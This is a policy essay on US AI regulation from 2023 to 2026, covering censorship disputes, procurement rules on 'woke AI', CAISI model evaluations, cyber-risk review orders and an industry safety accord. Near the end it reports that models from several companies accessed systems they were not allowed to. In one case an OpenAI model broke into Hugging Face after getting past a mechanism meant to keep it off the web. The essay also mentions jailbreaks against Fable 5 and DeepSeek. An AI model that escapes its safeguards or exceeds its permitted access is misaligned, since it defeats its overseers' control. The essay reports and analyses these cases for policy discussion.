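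Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls these demands subpoenas, but MLex and the Benton Institute describe letters. A company can decline a request made by letter, but may face a contempt case if it ignores a subpoena. The confusion may have arisen because Jordan had subpoenaed Google the week before over a different censorship complaint.

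Engadget also notes that companies such as Adobe and Nvidia run no speech platforms. Jordan's choice of companies makes more sense given the voluntary commitments of 2023, because the sixteen companies he contacted are exactly the sixteen that signed them. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

Jordan's request covered the period from January 2020, a year before Biden took office, to Biden's last day. It included internal discussions and any document about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs or outputs. A refusal to explain how to grow anthrax restricts output, so read literally, the request covered weapons safeguards as well as political ones. Jordan had accused Biden's officials of using safety to control speech, but his request did not distinguish safety measures from speech control.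 It also put some pressure on the companies, because an executive who must hand over every email about moderation to a hostile committee has a motive to moderate less, even where moderation is justified.

Ted Cruz's staff made the comparison with CISA in a Senate Commerce Committee paper. They warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" who had worked on social media were "setting their sights" on AI, and added that unelected officials have outsized power whoever is president. If that is right, the danger did not end with the Biden administration, and Republicans had as much reason as Democrats to write limits into law.

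Vice President JD Vance took the argument to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety. From the New World, a newsletter that welcomed the speech, reprints several passages. In one, Vance suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In another, he objected to the EU's Digital Services Act because it makes American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". These are complaints about market power and European speech law, and Vance did not call a weapons test censorship in either passage. Elsewhere in the speech he contrasted protecting a child from a predator online with stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation, which is the same kind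 of distinction that defenders of weapons safeguards make.

Vance's supporters combined the complaints. The newsletter's writer claims that Biden's order subjected American companies to "global AI governance", and that European governments were using it to censor American models. The order's statement of principles directs officials to seek common approaches with allies, but that directive gives no foreign regulator authority over American companies. The same writer says people in the AI safety movement want to pause research because they fear human extinction, which would not explain a wish to control what anyone thinks about elections.

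The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* gives the popular version of the charge. It calls AI safety "a smokescreen for political censorship" and predicts that a future Democratic administration would work with companies to widen the definition of harmful content through thousands of small changes that the public never sees. This is a fair description of how function creep could work inside a model. But the evidence it offers is that chatbots lecture people about gender identity and resist arguments on subjects such as climate change and voter ID. Even if these examples are all accurate, they show choices the companies made, and the article names no official who asked for them.

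### Evidence of pressure on AI companies

The public documents show that the Biden administration wanted AI companies to reduce bias in their products and that a federal agency recommended filters for false content. Both facts support the critics, because a government's preferences influence companies it has power over, even when it calls compliance voluntary.

The 2023 commitments come closest to jawboning. Company executives announced them at the White House while Congress was debating whether to regulate the industry, so they had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative. The commitments included research on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination" alongside tests for weapons and cyber risk. A company that had to discuss its weapons reports with the Commerce Department would also have had some reason to follow the department's advice on bias. But this kind of influence is hard to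 distinguish from agreement. Several signatories had published fairness principles years earlier, and they had commercial reasons to avoid a chatbot that insults its users.

In February 2024, less than four months after Biden signed the order, Google's image generator drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people. Google apologised and said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. One could suspect that the order encouraged such tuning, but that suspicion lacks the link the Supreme Court looked for in *Murthy v. Missouri*, from a particular official to a particular decision that the company would not have made anyway.

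Jordan's letters were an attempt to find that link. As far as the public record shows, they have not produced a message in which a federal official asked an AI company to make a model favour or avoid a political view. In September 2025 Alphabet's lawyers told the House Judiciary Committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company over COVID-19 content that broke none of its rules. That is serious, but the content was users' posts, not an AI model's answers. The committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) draws on documents it subpoenaed and counts more than a hundred closed-door meetings since 2020, but it concerns the European Commission's dealings with social media platforms. This material considerably strengthens the committee's case about social media, but its case about AI still depends mostly on the wording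 of the order and of NIST's profile.

Evidence of a threat could still emerge, since companies may have given the committee correspondence that it has not released. Pressure can also leave no written record. But a charge of coercion needs evidence of a threat, and its absence after an inquiry with access to sixteen companies is some evidence against the charge.

### Revocation, a new name and a revised framework

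Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of part of the federal code, places the revocation in paragraph (ggg) of a list in an order that undid many of Biden's actions. The revocation also ended the duty to report weapons tests. Three days later Trump signed another order, calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It directed the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to draw up an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

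The AI Safety Institute continued under another name after the review. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He gave no example of the institute censoring anything. In the same announcement, his department told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These had also been the institute's main testing subjects under Biden, so Lutnick was keeping its national security work while condemning the use of national security as a pretext.

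The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. The generative AI profile was an obvious target because it had whole categories for information integrity, bias and environmental impacts. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, so the administration was still interested in the content of AI output.

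Other parts of the plan closely resemble the weapons sections of Biden's order. The plan called for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. It also called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, a stronger version of a measure in section 4.4 of the order. Trump's officials had a strong incentive to expose the weapons work as a front for censorship, but they continued it.

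### What the defenders could and could not answer

People who defended testing AI models for weapons risks in 2025 described a much narrower activity than the one Lutnick condemned. After the Paris summit Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained that governments were paying too little attention to security, and he named the dangers of CBRN weapons in the hands of non-state groups and powerful AI systems acting on their own. In March Anthropic advised the White House to keep the government able to test models for national security risks, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic sells AI models and might gain from rules that burden its rivals, as Vance had suggested of large companies in general. Its proposal should be examined closely for that reason, but a test for pathogen design is still not a test for opinions.

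The institute's work supports this reply. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. They measured how well the models could help with biology, hacking and software development, and in Claude's case also how easily a user could get past the safeguards. They did not score answers about elections or gender. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said outright that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, but there was no such statement about the American institute.

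The people who worried about catastrophes and the people who worried about bias also did not form a single movement. In March 2023, after many researchers called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the proposal focused on imaginary dangers and neglected harms that were already happening, such as discrimination. Biden's order gave something to both groups. Presidents often do this to win broad support for a policy, so it is weak evidence that the groups share a hidden aim.

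The dates also count against the critics' claim that weapons control grew into speech control here. Biden's order cites earlier work on discrimination, including the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's original framework. NIST took its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research plan. The work on content therefore came first, and officials added the order's weapons provisions to an existing programme on bias and falsehood.

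The field's own vocabulary makes the defenders' case harder. NIST suggests grouping its twelve risks into categories drawn partly from an international scientific report on AI safety, published by the British government. The category of misuse by humans includes weapons, cyberattacks and information integrity. The American institute also issued guidance in November 2024 on labelling and detecting AI-made material. That guidance covered techniques such as watermarking, not whether a claim is true, but it meant that "we only test for weapons" was not quite true. Researchers who had accepted "safety" as a name for all these subjects while the word was popular should have expected opponents of one subject to attack all of them.

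Putting the two programmes in one order made the charge of censorship plausible. A citizen who read that the same agency was advising companies on both germ weapons and "false" content could reasonably ask where its authority stopped. The charge was still mostly wrong about how the order operated, because the binding duties on developers dealt with security and the advice on content carried no penalty. Biden's drafters could have avoided much of the trouble by writing two separate orders, or by adding one sentence that excluded lawful political speech from every test and report. Trump's revocation ended the mandatory weapons reports on his first day, but NIST's voluntary advice on misinformation was still in print six months later, when the Action Plan called for its removal.

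## The Trump administration's own rules on what AI may say

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order Trump signed on 23 July, sets terms for the content of AI answers. It applies to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, when a federal agency buys them. Its preamble calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a "pervasive and destructive" ideology and gives three examples of its influence. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

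Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

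That exception makes the neutrality principle less strict than it sounds. A vendor can be transparent about its judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), specifications or test results. A vendor could arguably sell a slanted model if it disclosed the slant. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

Under the order, each new contract must require compliance. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order imposes no fines and does not cover models sold to the public. It states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market. But at the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according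 to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

### What vendors have to hand over

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued detailed guidance on 11 December, about three weeks after its 120-day deadline. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so its neutrality rule no longer singles out one side's dogma.

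At a minimum, an agency must request four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance can request system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of political bias tests. Some of these tests use prompt pairs, in which a tester makes the same request about two opposed political positions and compares the answers. The agency can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any other government's rules, which would include those of American states and the European Union.

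Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them. It lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

An agency must judge from these documents whether a model complies, but OMB does not require it to run its own tests. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. That criticism is fair if the aim is to buy reliable software, but the light scrutiny is reassuring for anyone worried about official control of speech.

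GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, through which many agencies buy software. It went much further. It put both principles into the contract, named DEI again, and let the government test a model at any time, with its own benchmarks, for "unsolicited ideological content". The government would not have to disclose the questions or the method, so a vendor could have been suspended for failing a political test it had never seen.

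Another sentence in the draft would have affected weapons safeguards by barring a model from refusing government requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". A policy of refusing to help with nerve agents is discretionary wherever no law requires it. The draft did not oblige vendors to retrain their models, and it required them to report any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, so GSA seems to have wanted guardrails that would not block the government's own requests.

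A revised version of the GSA's AI clause drew more than 75 comments that summer. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports complaints that the term "unbiased AI principles" was vague. A coalition of contractors argued that companies supplying another company's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality.

GSA gave way on much of this in the final clause, which mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments, as Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually. But GSA kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. The clause took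 effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

The Pentagon kept the stronger wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo in which John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. To enforce the principles, Tenaglia supplied template contract language that buyers may adapt. Enforcement so far consists of paperwork and contract terms, and as far as the public record shows, no agency has yet cancelled a contract because a model broke either principle.

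### A buyer's choice, or an official definition of truth

The case for the order is that a government buying a chatbot for its staff may decide what kind it wants. A benefits office has good reason to reject one that makes up history or promotes a political party. Companies can still sell a different model to everyone else. The order also calls for neutrality, at least on its face, and does not require a model to favour Republicans.

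US courts accept much of this reasoning, within a limit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made organisations receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded programme. A clause that covers only the government's copy of a model is probably within that limit, and GSA's draft confined its tests to the model "as deployed and configured for government users". But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so changes made for federal buyers may reach everyone. This is a greater concern than it was with Biden's advice to agencies, because vendors could lose their contracts under Trump's order.

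Months before the order, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to Vance's promise in Paris that the administration would "ensure" that American AI was free from ideological bias. Cato liked his attack on European regulation but argued that keeping the promise would require either open regulation of AI content or a serious pressure campaign against Silicon Valley. It also argued that no model can be truly objective, because a chatbot that condemns genocide and avoids racial stereotypes reflects ideological choices, even if nearly everybody shares them. Cato preferred competition, which lets customers compare models and pick one. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a warning, because restrictions on topics like Tiananmen Square had damaged trust in its model abroad.

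Cato's prediction was about half right. The administration has not regulated the opinions of models sold to the public, and a purchasing rule that a vendor can decline is weaker than either method Cato described. But the president is still applying some pressure by setting terms for federal contracts and urging every company to meet the same standard. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal policy organisation, reached a similar view from the other side of politics, arguing that the order would promote censorship by denying contracts to companies that don't meet an agency's definition of truth and neutrality.

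The critics' best evidence is the order's definition of DEI, which includes the "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, the truth-seeking principle calls for an account of the evidence and its gaps, since researchers have studied the question for decades and still disagree about parts of it. But a model that gives that account has arguably incorporated a concept that the order treats as ideology. The order names no comparable dogma on the right. OMB reduced this problem by omitting DEI, but an official must still decide which judgments count as ideological.

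Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, makes a different objection in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* (2026). He thinks the order left companies legally free but made basic ethical protections politically risky by calling them "woke". He links this to the administration's decision in March 2026 to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That episode shows how severely the government can punish a vendor whose restrictions it dislikes. But the dispute was over what the military could do with a model, so it is weak evidence about an order on political bias.

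### Scoring Chinese government narratives

Lutnick condemned censorship when he renamed the testing institute CAISI, and within four months it was publishing measurements of political content. The Action Plan had assigned it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including for "malign foreign influence". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Thirteen of its 19 benchmarks measured performance, and others measured security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

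CAISI also asked the models "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. That can still be a small share of answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

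In December, CAISI scored a model from a second company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the dataset. If a question about Taiwan had ten talking points and the answer endorsed two, it would score 20%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded the dataset since September, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

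CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, but the definition doesn't quite describe that. A model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would endorse no talking points, so it might score low while censoring a great deal.

A private test in October 2026 gave more mixed results. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions on behalf of the testing company Vals AI, in several languages and with different descriptions of the user. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights and listed the main areas of abuse. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or portrays the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This definition openly takes a political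 standpoint, as any test of this kind must. Customers who dislike a private company's choice of standpoint can consult another tester, but a government's choice carries official authority, and the same government buys AI models and regulates their makers.

Even so, the US government has good reason to publish such scores. China imposes political content rules on its AI companies, and an official who uses a Chinese model to prepare a briefing on Taiwan should know how those rules affect the answers. CAISI's scores carried no penalty, but someone at CAISI or working with it had to decide which narratives were "inaccurate and misleading". Republicans had attacked CISA for making similar judgments about social media posts.

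CISA's work on speech also began with foreign influence, under a Trump appointee, and reached Americans' posts within two years. CAISI could score American models on domestic politics mainly by changing its list of questions and talking points. It has published no such score, and its more recent work suggests a move away from political scoring. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but includes no political score even though the model is Chinese.

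### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed extending bias rules well beyond federal purchasing. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduces a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, with two measures under the heading "Protecting Conservatives". One would write the woke AI order into statute, so that a later president could not simply revoke it. The other would require outside audits of AI systems to prevent discrimination based on political affiliation. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that every provider of a high-risk system would need a yearly audit, which would also look for "viewpoint discrimination".

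The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, which covers an earlier version from December 2025, describes high-risk systems as those that could pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or economic security, including some used in education, employment and law enforcement. An audit that caught a hiring program rejecting applicants because they had donated to Republicans would look much like ordinary civil rights enforcement. But viewpoint discrimination is a looser idea that could also describe a tutoring chatbot that treats one position on abortion as better argued than another. The auditor would then have to judge the content of the chatbot's answers.

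The Cato Institute opposes the audits, although it accepts that some AI labs have trained models to advance particular ideologies. It predicts an "AI-audit industrial complex" and worries that officials could use audits to pressure companies to follow political priorities. It also thinks the rule could hurt conservatives, because a chatbot for a religious audience leaves out some viewpoints on purpose. It warns that a model built for Jewish users might have to supply antisemitic content. That example assumes the law would classify such a product as high-risk, which seems doubtful for a chat app but quite possible for a religious school's tutoring software.

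Some of the bill's supporters oppose bias rules written by other people. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, praising her for carrying out Trump's policy against "algorithmic discrimination" mandates. The December version of the bill is itself such a mandate, with political affiliation among the protected characteristics. The White House preferred a lighter approach, and the law firm Latham & Watkins contrasts the draft with the administration's own legislative framework, which relies on existing agencies and industry standards.

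Blackburn's bill also contains strict rules on catastrophic misuse. The December version would require large developers to adopt protocols against catastrophic risk and report to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also forbid them to deploy an advanced system until they complied with a Department of Energy testing programme, which is close to a prior restraint. The March draft keeps an Energy Department programme to study loss of control and weaponisation. Blackburn wants both kinds of control, but her bill keeps them separate, with government scientists testing for weapons and outside auditors checking for political bias.

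### Content rules without a weapons mandate

The woke AI order seems to have arisen independently of safeguards against catastrophic misuse. It builds on Trump's 2020 order about trustworthy AI in government, and the complaints behind it concern race, sex and pronouns. It leaves enforcement to OMB and agency purchasing staff, who do not test AI for weapons risks. Its sponsors had attacked safety mandates as a cover for censorship.

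The federal government dropped its main catastrophic-risk mandate in January 2025, and by July it was setting terms for the political content of AI answers. That sequence counts against the argument that giving up such mandates protects speech. CAISI's work gives critics of such mandates some support, because an office that tests models for cyber and biological risks also scored political narratives, and it published both sets of results in the same report. But the White House assigned CAISI that task in a published plan, so the office did not drift into it unnoticed.

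Contractors put up the main resistance to the neutrality rules, and their complaints led GSA to cut most of the neutrality language. OMB's guidance is temporary, but the order has no expiry date.

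## Government review of frontier models for cyber risk in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in software and exploit them on its own. The company shared it only with selected partners, because criminals could have used it to break into hospitals or banks. Trump had ended the reporting requirement for such models on his first day back in office, but within weeks of the announcement his officials were discussing how to examine future models before their public release.

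### From Mythos to an executive order

In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering having several agencies review new models. Within days, Loesel (2026) attacked the idea in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. In Loesel's account, frontier models would go first to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Companies would in effect need the government's approval to release them.

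Anthropic and OpenAI had been voluntarily submitting models for testing since 2024 at what is now CAISI, and several other leading developers agreed to do the same in the week of the newspaper report. Loesel thought voluntary testing was enough, and favoured a suggestion by the AI policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies give CAISI any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release.

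On 22 May, Politico published a leaked draft of an executive order on AI. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The order gave the NSA a leading role but made the review of frontier models voluntary.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, is three pages long, and much of it concerns defending computer networks. For instance, it requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also requires prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which someone uses AI to break into a computer.

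Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave officials until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process to test models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy has a practical justification, since a developer that knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone has added a test of anything besides cyber capabilities.

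The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government can choose together.

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that can break into a bank's network. It consults the NSA, learns that the model is covered, and hands over access for 30 days. A few banks and water utilities then get the model and use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company offers it to everyone only later, and the order doesn't limit how long that takes, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

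Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause is valuable because such a requirement would closely resemble a prior restraint, but it only prevents officials from finding a licensing power in section 3. They could still look for one in another law, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also makes the order unenforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating 3(c).

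Trump's order contains no provision on speech, misinformation, bias or ideology. It directs officials to measure only cyber capability and does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Biden's order covered biological weapons, discrimination and "misleading" outputs in one document, so Trump's is much better drafted on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the change as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security.

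Some of the order's protections are weaker than they could be. It does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and it has no equivalent of the phrase in Biden's order that limited certain testing tools "solely" to guarding against weapons. It calls for restrictions on how the government may use models that companies hand over, but leaves officials to write them. CISA, which once came to treat voters' beliefs as a kind of infrastructure, helps design the framework and advises the NSA on which models to cover.

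The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the 2025 order against ideological bias among the president's earlier achievements on AI. This shows that the administration wanted to control both the political content of AI and its cyber risk, but the June order does not connect the two aims.

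### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export restrictions. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, which Anthropic had considered strong enough for a public release. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute the next day, set out the few facts then public.

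Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 give information about security weaknesses in websites. Frazier describes the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it did not unlock everything the model was supposed to refuse. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, told The Wall Street Journal that such information is far more useful to people defending websites than to people attacking them.

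The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and, in theory, some of Anthropic's own employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. To keep the models open to Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality, which a company that sells chatbot subscriptions does not normally know. It cut everyone off instead. Within a day, a restriction aimed at hacking had created a strong reason to check who users were.

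Fable 5 returned within weeks, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also published by Cato, reports that the model came back with tighter guardrails and now hands requests to weaker models more often. These changes are the clearest effect of the year's cyber controls on lawful speech. An engineer with a legitimate question about a server is now more likely to get a worse answer, because Anthropic had to satisfy officials worried about criminals. This resembles collateral censorship, although the speech is technical and not political.

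OpenAI delayed the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6, after a reported request from the White House rather than an export order. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight has good reason to treat such a request as more than a request.

Londoño complains that nobody outside the talks knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make one safe enough. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The government supported the later restrictions with verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation.

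Frazier judges the letter by basic principles of the rule of law. People should be able to learn and follow the rules that apply to them in advance, but Anthropic learned that export law covered its chatbot when the letter arrived, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. Officials should act only where they have clear authority, and Frazier cites research by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that export rules suit single transfers of fixed information between known parties and fit badly with a system that produces endless new answers for strangers. Like cases should be treated alike, yet other companies offered models with advanced cyber abilities and did not receive letters.

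Frazier wrote a day after the event, for an institute that is suspicious of most regulation. The government may have had classified evidence that justified its haste. But the legal route should trouble even those who trust the officials' judgement about Fable 5. The June order had disclaimed any power to license models, and the Commerce Department then used another law to take one off the market. Control widened in those ten days from voluntary testing to a compulsory restriction, though the stated concern was still cyber risk.

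### A framework that nobody has published

The framework that the order called for was due on 1 August. It was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which calls the result a de facto licensing system. Among other things, Conner writes, outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether a company that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose own institute has tested American models before their release.

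Four days before Lutnick's letter, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites objections. Contractors were able to get most of the neutrality language removed from GSA's clause because GSA had published its drafts, but people cannot object to vague terms in a framework they have not read.

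Londoño concludes that the improvised system may be worse than an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Londoño dislikes the FDA's methods and thinks it has sometimes delayed drugs for political reasons. But the FDA has to explain its decisions and base them on specific risks, and Congress supervises it. Under the improvised system, a company that disagrees with the White House about a model can do little except negotiate. Londoño calls the system a "licensing system in disguise" and predicts that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will face retaliation.

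That prediction goes further than the evidence. Anthropic had not refused to be tested, so its case shows that cooperation does not protect a company, but is little evidence of what happens to one that declines. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing still treats non-participation as a real possibility and warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out.

### The September order and the industry accord

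On 29 September, Trump signed two documents on AI, which he now called "super intelligence". The first, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the new name in letters, press statements, websites and reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between two names, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to this one.

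The order controls only the government's own wording, as an employer's style guide would, so companies and citizens can still say "artificial intelligence". Its more important provision gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the current one. The wording of that draft deserves more attention than the name, because a new definition can widen a mandate even if the text of the mandate stays the same.

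The second document was a two-page accord, signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should establish. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that those controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

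Several of the companies' models had recently accessed systems they were not supposed to. Anthropic had disclosed four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed others. In the best-known case, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the model had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Deutscher also notes that the six companies already followed several of the practices in the accord.

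None of the published descriptions of the accord mentions political content, misinformation or bias. The only term in them that could be read broadly enough to include politics is "alignment". Engineers usually use it to mean that a model does what its developers and users intend, but it can also mean agreement with human values, which can include political values. Under the accord, however, the companies monitor alignment themselves and report to their own boards, so no official decides what the term means.

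| Measure (2026) | Force | Subject | Terms on speech or ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Voluntary for developers | Cyber capabilities | None |
| Commerce Department letter, 12 June | Binding on Anthropic | Foreign nationals' access to two models | None reported |
| Framework under the June order | Voluntary in form | Access to covered models before release | Unknown; unpublished in mid-October |
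| Order on "super intelligence", 29 September | Binding on agencies | The government's own vocabulary | None reported, apart from the new name |
| Industry accord, 29 September | Voluntary | Internal controls and audits | None reported |

The government announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He still opposed legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters "this is a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, calls for tighter rules were growing at the time of the signing.

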